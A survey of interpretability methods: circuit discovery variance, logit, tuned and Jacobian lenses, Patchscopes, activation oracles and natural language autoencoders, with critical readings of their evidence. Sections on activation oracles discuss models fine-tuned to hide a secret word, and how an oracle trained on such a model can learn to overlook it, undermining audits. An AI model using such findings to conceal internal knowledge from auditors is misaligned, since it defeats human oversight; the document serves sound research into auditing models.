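Méloux and colleagues found that EAP-IG returns noticeably different circuits when it runs on new samples of the same data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of this variation to how the method weights its gradients. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, although the activation may change at some steps and not at others.

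Suppose an activation doesn't change in the first of two steps and rises by 10 in the second, while the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives a score of $10 \times 0.5 = 5$. Multiplying each gradient by the change in its own step gives $1 \times 0 + 0 \times 10 = 0$, which is correct because the activation changed only when the output was insensitive to it. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, uses this second rule. Circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more, at a similar level of faithfulness, so some of the variation between samples was estimation noise.

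Another part comes from the score's denominator. Miller and colleagues had found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and worried that a circuit could look faithful on average because extreme errors cancel. Wu and colleagues measure the error on a single prompt as $|1 - f|$. If changing the prompt raises the full model's preference for the right answer by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, then $f$ is 21 and the error is 20. If the two changes on another prompt are 0.8 and 0.5, the error is 0.375. The first error is more than 50 times as large, even though the gap between the circuit and the model is smaller on the first prompt (0.2) than on the second (0.3).

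Wu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The most extreme errors usually occurred where the full model's own change was close to zero, while the unnormalised gap tended to be larger where the model's change was larger. They consider this kind of variance largely benign. Their explanation is convincing for the extreme values, but it is less clear whether it accounts for the ordinary spread that Miller and colleagues reported, where the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

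### Many circuits for one mechanism

Some differences remain even with more data and better estimates. Wu and colleagues also found circuits for individual prompts and compared them across sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that shared almost no edges. They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

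Two circuits can have different edges and still represent the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence like "A B C D", some unrelated words, then "A B C", and must continue with "D". They varied only how common the words were in the training data, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits extracted from the same frequency band. Yet a circuit from one sample did almost as well on another sample's test prompts, with an accuracy ratio between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models.

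The differences between circuits for common and rare words were just as superficial. Some edges appeared only in circuits for one frequency condition. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these edges to the core shared by all conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose 81% to 97% as much as it did on the condition the edges came from. They call this "phantom specialization". If a model has several interchangeable routes, a search that removes edges one by one has to keep some of them, and small differences in the data can determine which.

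They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations had already confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so edges do not always transfer under this test.

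These results also depend partly on resampling. When activations outside the circuit were set to zero instead, the circuits in the three largest Pythia models fell to near-chance accuracy, which left little to compare. In the full models, swapping activations between common-word and rare-word prompts gave the predicted answer at least 94% of the time for all but the smallest. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer. The swaps are therefore better evidence that the model represents answers the same way for common and rare words than that it computes them by the same steps.

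A circuit's score also depends on how the test treats edges. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges, so an incomplete circuit could look nearly perfect. Miller and colleagues had found higher scores for Wang and colleagues' circuit when they worked with edges, so the direction of the effect also varies.

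### Several mechanisms in one circuit

Testing a circuit on another set of prompts is more informative than counting the edges it shares with another circuit. Rai and colleagues tested circuits this way in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 136 pairs of task variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. For example, one circuit in Qwen scored 0.93 at finding the object in the first box in a list, but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth box.

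The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence for different mechanisms. A one-way transfer may only mean that one circuit contains most of what the other needs. Edge overlap would not have distinguished these outcomes. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. Pairs that did not transfer at all had a lower median of 0.45, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found an average overlap of only 0.37 between frequency bands whose circuits seemed to do the same thing.

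A single circuit can also combine different mechanisms and still score well. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama using an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about objects in boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Since 98% of its edges were in at least one of the separate circuits, it most likely combined two mechanisms and was not a single mechanism shared by both tasks. A researcher who thought of the mixture as one task would have had no reason to suspect this from the scores alone.

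## Reading activations as words with the logit lens, the tuned lens and Patchscopes

To learn what an activation inside a model contains, which circuit scores do not show, researchers often decode it into words. As *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) recounts, they have concluded from such readings that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before producing another language, and that a single activation carries information about words several positions ahead. At least two frameworks unify the decoding methods, but methods within the same framework can give different readings of the same activation.

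### Two lenses

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats an activation from the middle of a model as if it came from the last layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, norm is the model's final rescaling step, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The lens needs no training, but it assumes that every layer stores a given concept along the same direction. Suppose the last layer uses the first coordinate for "cat" and the second for "dog", but layer 10 uses the reverse, and later layers swap the two coordinates. At layer 10, the activation (1, 0) stands for "dog", but the logit lens gives "cat".

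Nora Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for such differences. It adds a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ for each layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, write it as

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training makes the result as close as possible to the model's final output distribution $p_L$, as measured by KL divergence and averaged over a large amount of text:

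$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_L \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell)\big)\big]$$

In the example, $A_{10}$ would learn to swap the two coordinates.

The lenses differ most in early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) summarises Belrose and colleagues' finding that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, favours certain tokens, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

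The tuned lens is harder to interpret in those layers. When Gupta and colleagues applied it to the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the model's final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions. They conclude that models start with statistical guesses and then refine them.

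But the common words could come from the lens rather than the model. If an activation contained no information about the next token, training could set $A_\ell$ to zero and choose $b_\ell$ so that the lens always gave roughly the average distribution of next tokens, which common words dominate. Gupta and colleagues ran ablations on the lens and took the results to confirm that it reflects the information in early layers. Even so, a trained lens would favor common words when an activation contains little information, whether or not the model itself promotes them.

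Their evidence is stronger for the middle layers. While a model answered multiple-choice questions, they replaced its activation with one from a task about whether a text is positive or negative. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but beyond a certain layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top, so an experiment that did not use the lens supports the lens reading.

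### Skipping ahead to the answer

The training objective of the tuned lens causes a different problem when a model computes an answer in steps. Suppose a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, so the model has to compute "heart" before "four". Let the activation have two coordinates, the first for "heart" and the second for "four". In a middle layer it is (1, 0), and later layers turn it into (0, 1). The logit lens outputs "heart" at the middle layer. But if the training text contains many prompts like this one, the tuned lens minimizes its training loss by mapping (1, 0) to (0, 1). It then outputs "four" at a layer where the model has only computed "heart".

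Real training text is more varied, so the effect should be less clear-cut. Still, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, so they consider it less useful than the logit lens for inspecting internal computation. This finding doesn't count against using the tuned lens to measure how early the output becomes predictable, because the lens is trained to predict the output from earlier layers.

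Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, which replaces the remaining layers with their average effect:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at position $t$ affects the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The average covers a thousand prompts, so the lens picks out words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens. In the models Gurnee and colleagues studied, the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers but differ in earlier layers, where the Jacobian lens still gives meaningful words.

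The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all apply a linear or affine map and then the unembedding. But Barez and colleagues describe the first two as estimates of the next token and the Jacobian lens as a measure of influence on outputs. A word can rank highly under the Jacobian lens even if the model is not about to output it.

The Jacobian lens does not always work better in practice. A LessWrong post, *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports that the lens's best configuration in early layers had a median rank of about 400, roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens. On one metric, an apparent success came from predicting commas, spaces and other filler.

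### How Patchscopes describes other methods

With Patchscopes, researchers can use a language model to decode its own activations. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, take an activation from one run and insert it into another run whose prompt encourages the model to put the activation into words. The source consists of a prompt $S$, a position $i$, a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a layer $\ell$. The target has its own prompt $T$, position $i^*$, model $\mathcal{M}^*$ and layer $\ell^*$, and a mapping $f$ connects the two:

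$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f\big(h_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The target model then continues from the inserted activation. For example, the target prompt might be "red → red; seven → seven; ?", with the activation inserted at the question mark. The prompt encourages the model to repeat whatever token the activation stands for. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this the token identity Patchscope. They describe many earlier methods with the same settings:

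| Method | Target prompt | Mapping | Target layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit lens | makes no difference | none | last |
| tuned lens | makes no difference | learned affine map | last |
| token identity Patchscope | repeated tokens | none | same as source |
| causal tracing | source prompt with noise | none | same as source |
| attention knockout | source prompt | replace with zeros | several |

The target prompt makes no difference to the lenses because only the unembedding follows the last layer.

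Attention knockout, a form of ablation that blocks parts of the model's attention, fits the formula only nominally. Its mapping turns every activation into zeros, so the content of the source activation has no effect on the result. Knockout measures whether the model's output depends on the blocked attention, rather than what an activation contains, as the logit lens does.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also list probing among the methods that "can be viewed as Patchscopes", but they give its configuration as "N/A". A probe outputs a class, so there is no activation to insert into a second run. They value the notation because it links methods that seem unrelated and makes untried combinations easy to see, but they do not regard it as a contribution in itself.

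### What a target run can add

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared one such combination, the token identity Patchscope, with both lenses on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. They counted how often each method's top token matched the model's final prediction. From layer 10 onwards, the Patchscope did best on all four models, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In earlier layers, every method did badly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

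The methods were not compared on quite equal terms. The Patchscopes paper used a version of the tuned lens that predicts the last layer's activation by linear regression, rather than one trained to minimise KL divergence from the output. It also notes that a Patchscope runs all the remaining layers, which the lenses skip. Some of the gain may therefore come from this extra computation.

They also tested whether activations contain facts. To find the largest city in the United States, for instance, they inserted the activation for "States" at the end of "The largest city in x". They compared this method with a probe on twelve tasks in GPT-J. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six tasks and the probe on one. For company CEOs, the Patchscope scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%.

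The scoring rules favoured the Patchscope. The Patchscope succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer, while the probe had a single guess. A probe can also choose only among the answers in its training data. On an additional task, naming a country's capital, the probe scored 0% and the Patchscope 61.6%. Almost every country has a different capital, so a probe tested on new countries was almost certain to score 0%, whatever the activations contained.

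But the 61.6% does not show that the activations contain the capitals either. An activation might contain only "France", and the target run might then retrieve "Paris" from the model's weights, as it would if someone typed the question. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the patch can add information. They claim only that the activation, without its original context, contains enough for the model to extract the answer, which is weaker than claiming that the source run had already computed the capital.

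The target prompt can also contribute to the output. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used Patchscopes to get short free-text descriptions of people and places. As Vicuna 13B processed "Paris Hilton", the descriptions moved from rigatoni to Hilton Hotels and then to the right person. But from layer 7 onwards they included "x is a placeholder", which describes the "x" in the target prompt. The earlier layers of the target run still contained the original "x", and later tokens could read it there.

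### Encoders, decoders and edits

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, unified a partly different set of methods. Ghandeharioun is an author of this paper as well. Their framework encodes an activation $x$ as a list of feature values $z$, lets researchers edit the list, and decodes the result:

$$z = \sigma(xD), \qquad z' = \mathrm{Edit}(z), \qquad \hat{x}' = z'D^{-1}$$

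where $\sigma$ is often the identity and $D$ depends on the method:

| Method | What $D$ contains | What a feature stands for |
|---|---|---|
| logit lens | the unembedding matrix | a vocabulary token |
| tuned lens | the learned map combined with the unembedding matrix | a vocabulary token |
| probe | one learned direction | the property in the training labels |
| sparse autoencoder | thousands of learned directions | unknown until someone labels it |

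This framework has a place for probes and sparse autoencoders, but not for a second prompt, so it leaves out the token identity Patchscope.

Only the sparse autoencoder comes with a decoder. For the lenses, Bhalla and colleagues used a pseudoinverse, which finds the activation whose feature values come closest to the edited list. An exact match is usually impossible, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has coordinates. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the score for "tea" is the first, the score for "coffee" is the second, and the score for "drink" is their sum. The activation (2, 1) gives scores of 2, 1 and 3. Promoting "coffee" means setting its score to 1.5 times the highest score, or 4.5. No activation gives scores of 2, 4.5 and 3, so the decoder returns (0.83, 3.33), which gives scores of 0.83, 3.33 and 4.17. "Coffee" has risen less than intended,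 and "drink" still has the highest score.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama3-8B. They used 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco. After each edit, they checked whether the model wrote about the topic and had another language model rate the text's coherence. To edit with a probe, they added the probe's direction to the activation.

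The lenses did better than sparse autoencoders and probes on these topics, and the logit lens generally did best when the edits were equally large. But success varied across topics and models, and the edits often made the text less coherent. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better overall.

Bhalla and colleagues treat the success rate as a measure of whether a method's explanations are correct. This seems too generous to the lenses. The edit pushes the activation towards what the unembedding matrix maps to "coffee". Layers add to the residual stream, so part of that push can reach the output directly. The model could start writing about coffee even if the logit lens had completely misread the original activation. Topics that consist of a word or a short phrase also suit methods whose features are vocabulary tokens. Bhalla and colleagues describe their tests as an upper bound in the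 easiest settings. The results are informative as a comparison of ways to control a model.

### Agreement on 8,864 steps of reasoning

Both frameworks include the logit lens and the tuned lens, and Patchscopes treats the logit lens as one of its own settings. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the methods' readings agree, as part of a study of whether language models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. At each step of the reasoning, they used the logit lens to find the probability of the correct answer, and they counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3.

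To check the lens, they applied Patchscopes to 8,864 steps from three models and seven benchmarks:

| Result | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| the two methods agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| only Patchscopes finds the answer | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| only the logit lens finds the answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative. It almost never finds an answer that Patchscopes misses, while Patchscopes detects commitment in many more cases. In one example that supports this, a model looking for the minimum of an expression had nearly stated the answer by writing that the expression was at least 16, yet the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability reached 1.00 only at the next step, when the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16."

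The rival explanation is that the target run supplies the answer. Halfway through a problem, an activation may contain enough information for the target run's remaining layers to finish the calculation, just as "France" is enough to get "Paris". Some of the benchmarks also have few possible answers, so a target run could sometimes guess correctly. If the target run does supply the answer, Patchscopes produces one before the model has committed to it, and the lens is correct in showing no commitment.

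The final-layer results narrow this down a little, because the logit lens gives the model's own next-token distribution at that layer and so cannot misread its next-token prediction. If only Patchscopes finds the answer there, it has found something other than the predicted next token. Either the activation holds the answer for later use or the target run computed it. A control that inserts activations from points where the model cannot yet know the answer, and counts how often the right one still appears, could help separate these possibilities. Without it, the 24.4% is hard to interpret as a measure of what the logit lens misses.

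The agreement in the middle layers is also weaker support for the lens than it appears. If the lens had never found an answer in those layers, the column would be the same. The methods would still agree on the 75.6% of steps where Patchscopes found nothing, and the lens would still never succeed where Patchscopes failed.

Li and colleagues also trained a tuned lens on 30 problems. Its yes-or-no results matched those of the logit lens on 99.2% to 100% of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. They conclude that the simple assumption behind the logit lens does not bias their measurements. However, the test only measures whether one token passes a threshold, so the lenses could differ on every other word. The result therefore may not contradict what Gurnee and colleagues found about skipping ahead, although it seems to. High agreement can also occur because positive results are rare.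 Two lenses that each detected the answer on 0.4% of steps, and never on the same ones, would still agree on 99.2% of steps.

There is some causal evidence that the direction the logit lens reads matters. Li and colleagues changed the activation $h$ along the answer's unembedding direction $d$, a vector of length 1:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a planning benchmark, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of 20 problems. But they tried values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. A value of 1 removes the component along $d$, while 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. In one case at $\alpha = 10$, the model produced only repeated fragments of the answer. Some of the effect may therefore come from damage to the model.

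### Vectors that steer a model but are hard to read

Methods can also give conflicting results about whether an activation contains anything usable. A function vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without them. Adding it to a model's activations on a new prompt can make the model do the task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without any examples. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested such vectors on 12 tasks in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Nadaf expected steering with these vectors to fail wherever the logit lens could not decode the answer.

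The results were mostly the opposite. Nadaf counted steering as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%, and the lens as successful if, at some layer, its top ten tokens included the right one on more than 10% of examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the lens failed. The reverse happened in only three. Applying the unembedding to the vectors themselves produced incoherent lists of tokens, even when steering accuracy was above 90%.

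Nadaf's explanation is that the vectors carry instructions instead of answers. This is plausible, because an instruction to give the opposite of a word does not contain "cold" and need not decode to it. It also makes the main result less surprising. The lens was applied to activations from the unsteered model on prompts without examples, and that model may not have been doing the task yet.

Still, the lens readings for Llama and Gemma barely changed after steering, although the steered models gave correct answers. Different scoring rules may partly explain this. On most tasks, steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, while a lens reading had to give the answer as the next token. The layer matters too. The vectors worked best when added in layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable only in layers 28 to 32. Steering, like a Patchscope, lets the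 remaining layers process the inserted information, so it can succeed even if that information is not yet in a form the unembedding can decode.

Nadaf found that a tuned lens closed only one of 14 gaps between steering and the logit lens. But Nadaf used a restricted version that could only rescale and shift each coordinate, and trained it to match the last layer's activation. Unlike the usual tuned lens, it could not have swapped the coordinates in the "cat" and "dog" example. Gupta and colleagues use the name for a full affine map fitted to the output distribution, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues use it for a regression on the last layer's activations. The failure of Nadaf's version is therefore weak evidence that the others would fail.

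A small non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where steering worked but the logit lens failed. None of the decoders Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five. Nadaf also trained the probes on a control task to check that they were not just learning which answers are common. The control ruled out six apparent successes at naming the colours of objects.

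## Reading activations as sentences with activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

A lens returns a list of words, and a Patchscope uses a model that was not trained to read activations. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to take an activation as input and write about it in sentences. The Patchscopes framework can express this method by treating the verbaliser as the target model. The two main kinds of verbaliser are activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. Both write fluent English, but they are trained on different objectives.

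### Two ways to train a verbaliser

Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in 2025. An oracle answers questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" In the version that Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe, the oracle's prompt contains ten placeholder tokens, one for each activation from the model under study. At an early layer, the oracle's own activation $r$ at a placeholder becomes

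$$\tilde r = r + s\,\|r\|\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

where $h$ is the activation to describe and $s$ is normally 1. If $r$ is (3, 4) and $h$ is (0, 2), the result is (3, 9). It would also be (3, 9) if $h$ were (0, 20), so the oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on about a million examples, each of which pairs stored activations with a desired answer. The tasks include questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification and predicting the text around an activation. Training makes the desired answer $y$ to a question $q$ as probable as possible:

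$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\phi(y \mid q, h)\big]$$

This requires answers that researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without them. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, trains two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both try to minimise the squared error:

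$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

FVE is the fraction of variance explained, and $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to read short texts and guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They first trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these guesses, then penalised drifting too far from them during the main training. So the readable style comes from Claude's guesses rather than the reconstruction objective.

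An activation oracle is judged by whether it gives the expected answer, which it can do without using the activation. A natural language autoencoder is judged by whether it can rebuild the activation from its description, and it can do this even when the description is false.

### What the developers' tests establish

The most convincing tests of oracles use information that isn't in the text. Torrielli and colleagues used copies of a model, each of which had learned to give hints about one of 20 secret words without naming it. They gave an oracle the activations from the end of a prompt such as "Hint me" and asked for the word. Four oracles were right in 17% to 65% of samples, and since the prompts don't contain the word, the oracles must have got it from the activations. This supports the claim in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* that oracles can uncover secret knowledge models acquire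 through fine-tuning.

Accuracy depends on how researchers use the oracle. For one model, it was 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through the network and 6% with activations from the middle. Accuracy rose for all four oracles when they scored each of the 20 words instead of writing an answer freely, and it more than doubled in the best case. Prompting the oracle for a confidence rating did not help. In one pair of samples, it output 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one.

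The autoencoders for three Claude models reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether descriptions contained information the activation should carry, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it. Results on five such tests improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so there is little sign that the two models rely on a private code.

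However, the descriptions often contain confabulations, or invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the text. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the pattern was noisy. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training, even though this pattern suggests that training should reduce it. All these checks concern claims about the input text, because nobody has ground truth for claims about what a model is thinking.

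Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned their verbaliser into an oracle by fine-tuning it to answer questions. They did this at four stages of autoencoder training, and each time the result beat an oracle that had no autoencoder training. But further training on reconstruction did not steadily improve the answers, and a version trained only on Claude's guesses sometimes did better than later ones. Training a model to reproduce the text just before an activation, which is simpler and takes less compute, often prepared it about as well. Better reconstruction is therefore an unreliable sign of better question answering, even for the same model.

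### Answers that do not need the activation

A description of an activation is useful for interpretability if it contains privileged information, which is information that people can get from the model's internal state but not from its input and output. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this for Patchscopes and for LIT, a question-answering method of the same kind as activation oracles. They used questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses, and added a baseline that saw only the input text and the question. Average accuracy on six tasks was as follows:

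| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

A high score on these tasks is therefore no evidence of privileged information. The verbaliser might recover the input text from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues showed this is feasible by training a separate model to reconstruct the text. Answers based on its reconstructions were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the tasks.

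They then needed facts that only the model under study had learned, so they invented people, gave them attributes such as favourite foods and sports, and fine-tuned the model on their biographies until it learned these facts. Neither Patchscopes nor LIT recovered any of the attributes.

When Li and colleagues also taught the verbaliser a larger set of invented facts, LIT's accuracy averaged 0.24 over the six attributes, but 0.27 when the activations came from an ordinary model that had never learned about these people. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. Either way, the answers can't be evidence of what the model under study knew, because accuracy was no higher when it knew the facts.

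The secret-word results are less vulnerable to this objection because nobody told the oracle which word each model was hiding. But those results do not extend to every kind of hidden knowledge. Torrielli and colleagues mention that activation oracles also give few correct answers about invented people.

Oracles can also answer by paraphrasing the text around an activation, which makes up much of their training. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this paraphrasing and says the answers are often too vague to be wrong. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post about the same work, reports that 49.4% of the answers were generic. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes training data that oracles cannot answer correctly just by recovering nearby text, and reports modest reductions in vagueness and hallucination.

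An oracle can also learn to overlook something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide a word such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. One would expect such an oracle to be especially good at finding that copy's word. In the setting with the clearest effect, the results were:

| Oracle's training activations | Hidden word recovered |
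|---|---|
| from the original model | 94% |
| from a copy with a different hidden word | 71% |
| from a copy with the same hidden word | 35% |

Probes could still detect the word inside the oracle even when the oracle's answers did not mention it. The oracle plausibly learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training activation and so never helped distinguish one example from another. The differences were smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about their secret. Still, training an oracle on a suspicious model could cause the oracle to miss what the auditor is looking for, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that nothing is there.

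### Identifying an activation without describing it

Autoencoders avoid some of these problems because nobody asks a leading question. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the reconstruction score. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation occurs around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs to identify the activation. If so, the score would be the same even if the second part were false or missing.

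In principle, the reconstruction error could be zero even if every description were false. Suppose all the texts are about dogs or cats, and the verbaliser writes "cats" for dogs and "dogs" for cats. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, so it learns to return a cat activation given the word "dogs". Claude's guesses make such a swap unlikely, but the reconstruction objective doesn't penalise it.

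Retrieval tests have the same limitation. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently built a similar autoencoder, used it to describe 1,000 activations, and converted each description back into an activation. In 95.7% of cases, the reconstruction was closer to its original than to any of the other 999 activations. Chalnev notes that this mostly confirms that the round trip works, "not that the descriptions are good", and recommends a linear probe to anyone who knows in advance what they want to ask.

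In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) first tested identification by checking whether the reconstructor's output for a description was closer to the true activation than its output for descriptions of other conversations. It was closer in all 320 comparisons. A harder test changed a single claim in the description, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The output for the original description was closer to the true activation than the output for the altered one only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%, which includes chance.

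This is partly because the reconstructor was more sensitive to a change of wording than to a false claim. Altering one claim in a description increased the angle between the rebuilt and true activations by 0.06 degrees on average, while rewording a description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The 60.2% may make the reconstructor look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true, but some of their claims may have been false before editing. If an edit replaces one false claim with another, even a perfect judge has no reason to prefer the original. The problem could be serious, because Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the text did not support 93% of the claims from Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, the model Denamganaï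 studied. A fairer test would alter only claims that someone had first checked against the conversation.

Lek and colleagues also evaluated three other released autoencoders and found that 76% to 83% of each one's claims were unsupported, meaning that the preceding text contradicted them or did not contain them. This criterion may be too strict for a verbaliser, since it could count a correct claim about what the model plans to write next as unsupported. But many of the errors were inventions, such as wrong names for a person whose real name was in the text.

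When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. They cite an earlier replication that found the same pattern, with the share of plausible statements falling from 21% to 7.6% during training. That replication also included an autoencoder that started from deliberately false guesses. Only 0.7% of its statements were plausible, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal autoencoder. Both usually named the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction. This result is close to the dogs-and-cats example and is the best evidence that Šekrst and Geld's objection matters in practice.

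False descriptions can still be informative. A separate model given only the descriptions from the released autoencoders classified the underlying texts correctly 79% to 86% of the time. For example, a description that names an invented king from the right dynasty still indicates that the text is about history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes rather than relying on individual claims.

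### Proposed repairs

One repair is to change what training rewards, because, as Lek and colleagues point out, the reconstruction score can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly says it is horizontal. This rules out two of the four possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0). If the reconstructor must give a single guess of length 1, its expected squared error is 2 with or without the description, so including it doesn't improve the verbaliser's score.

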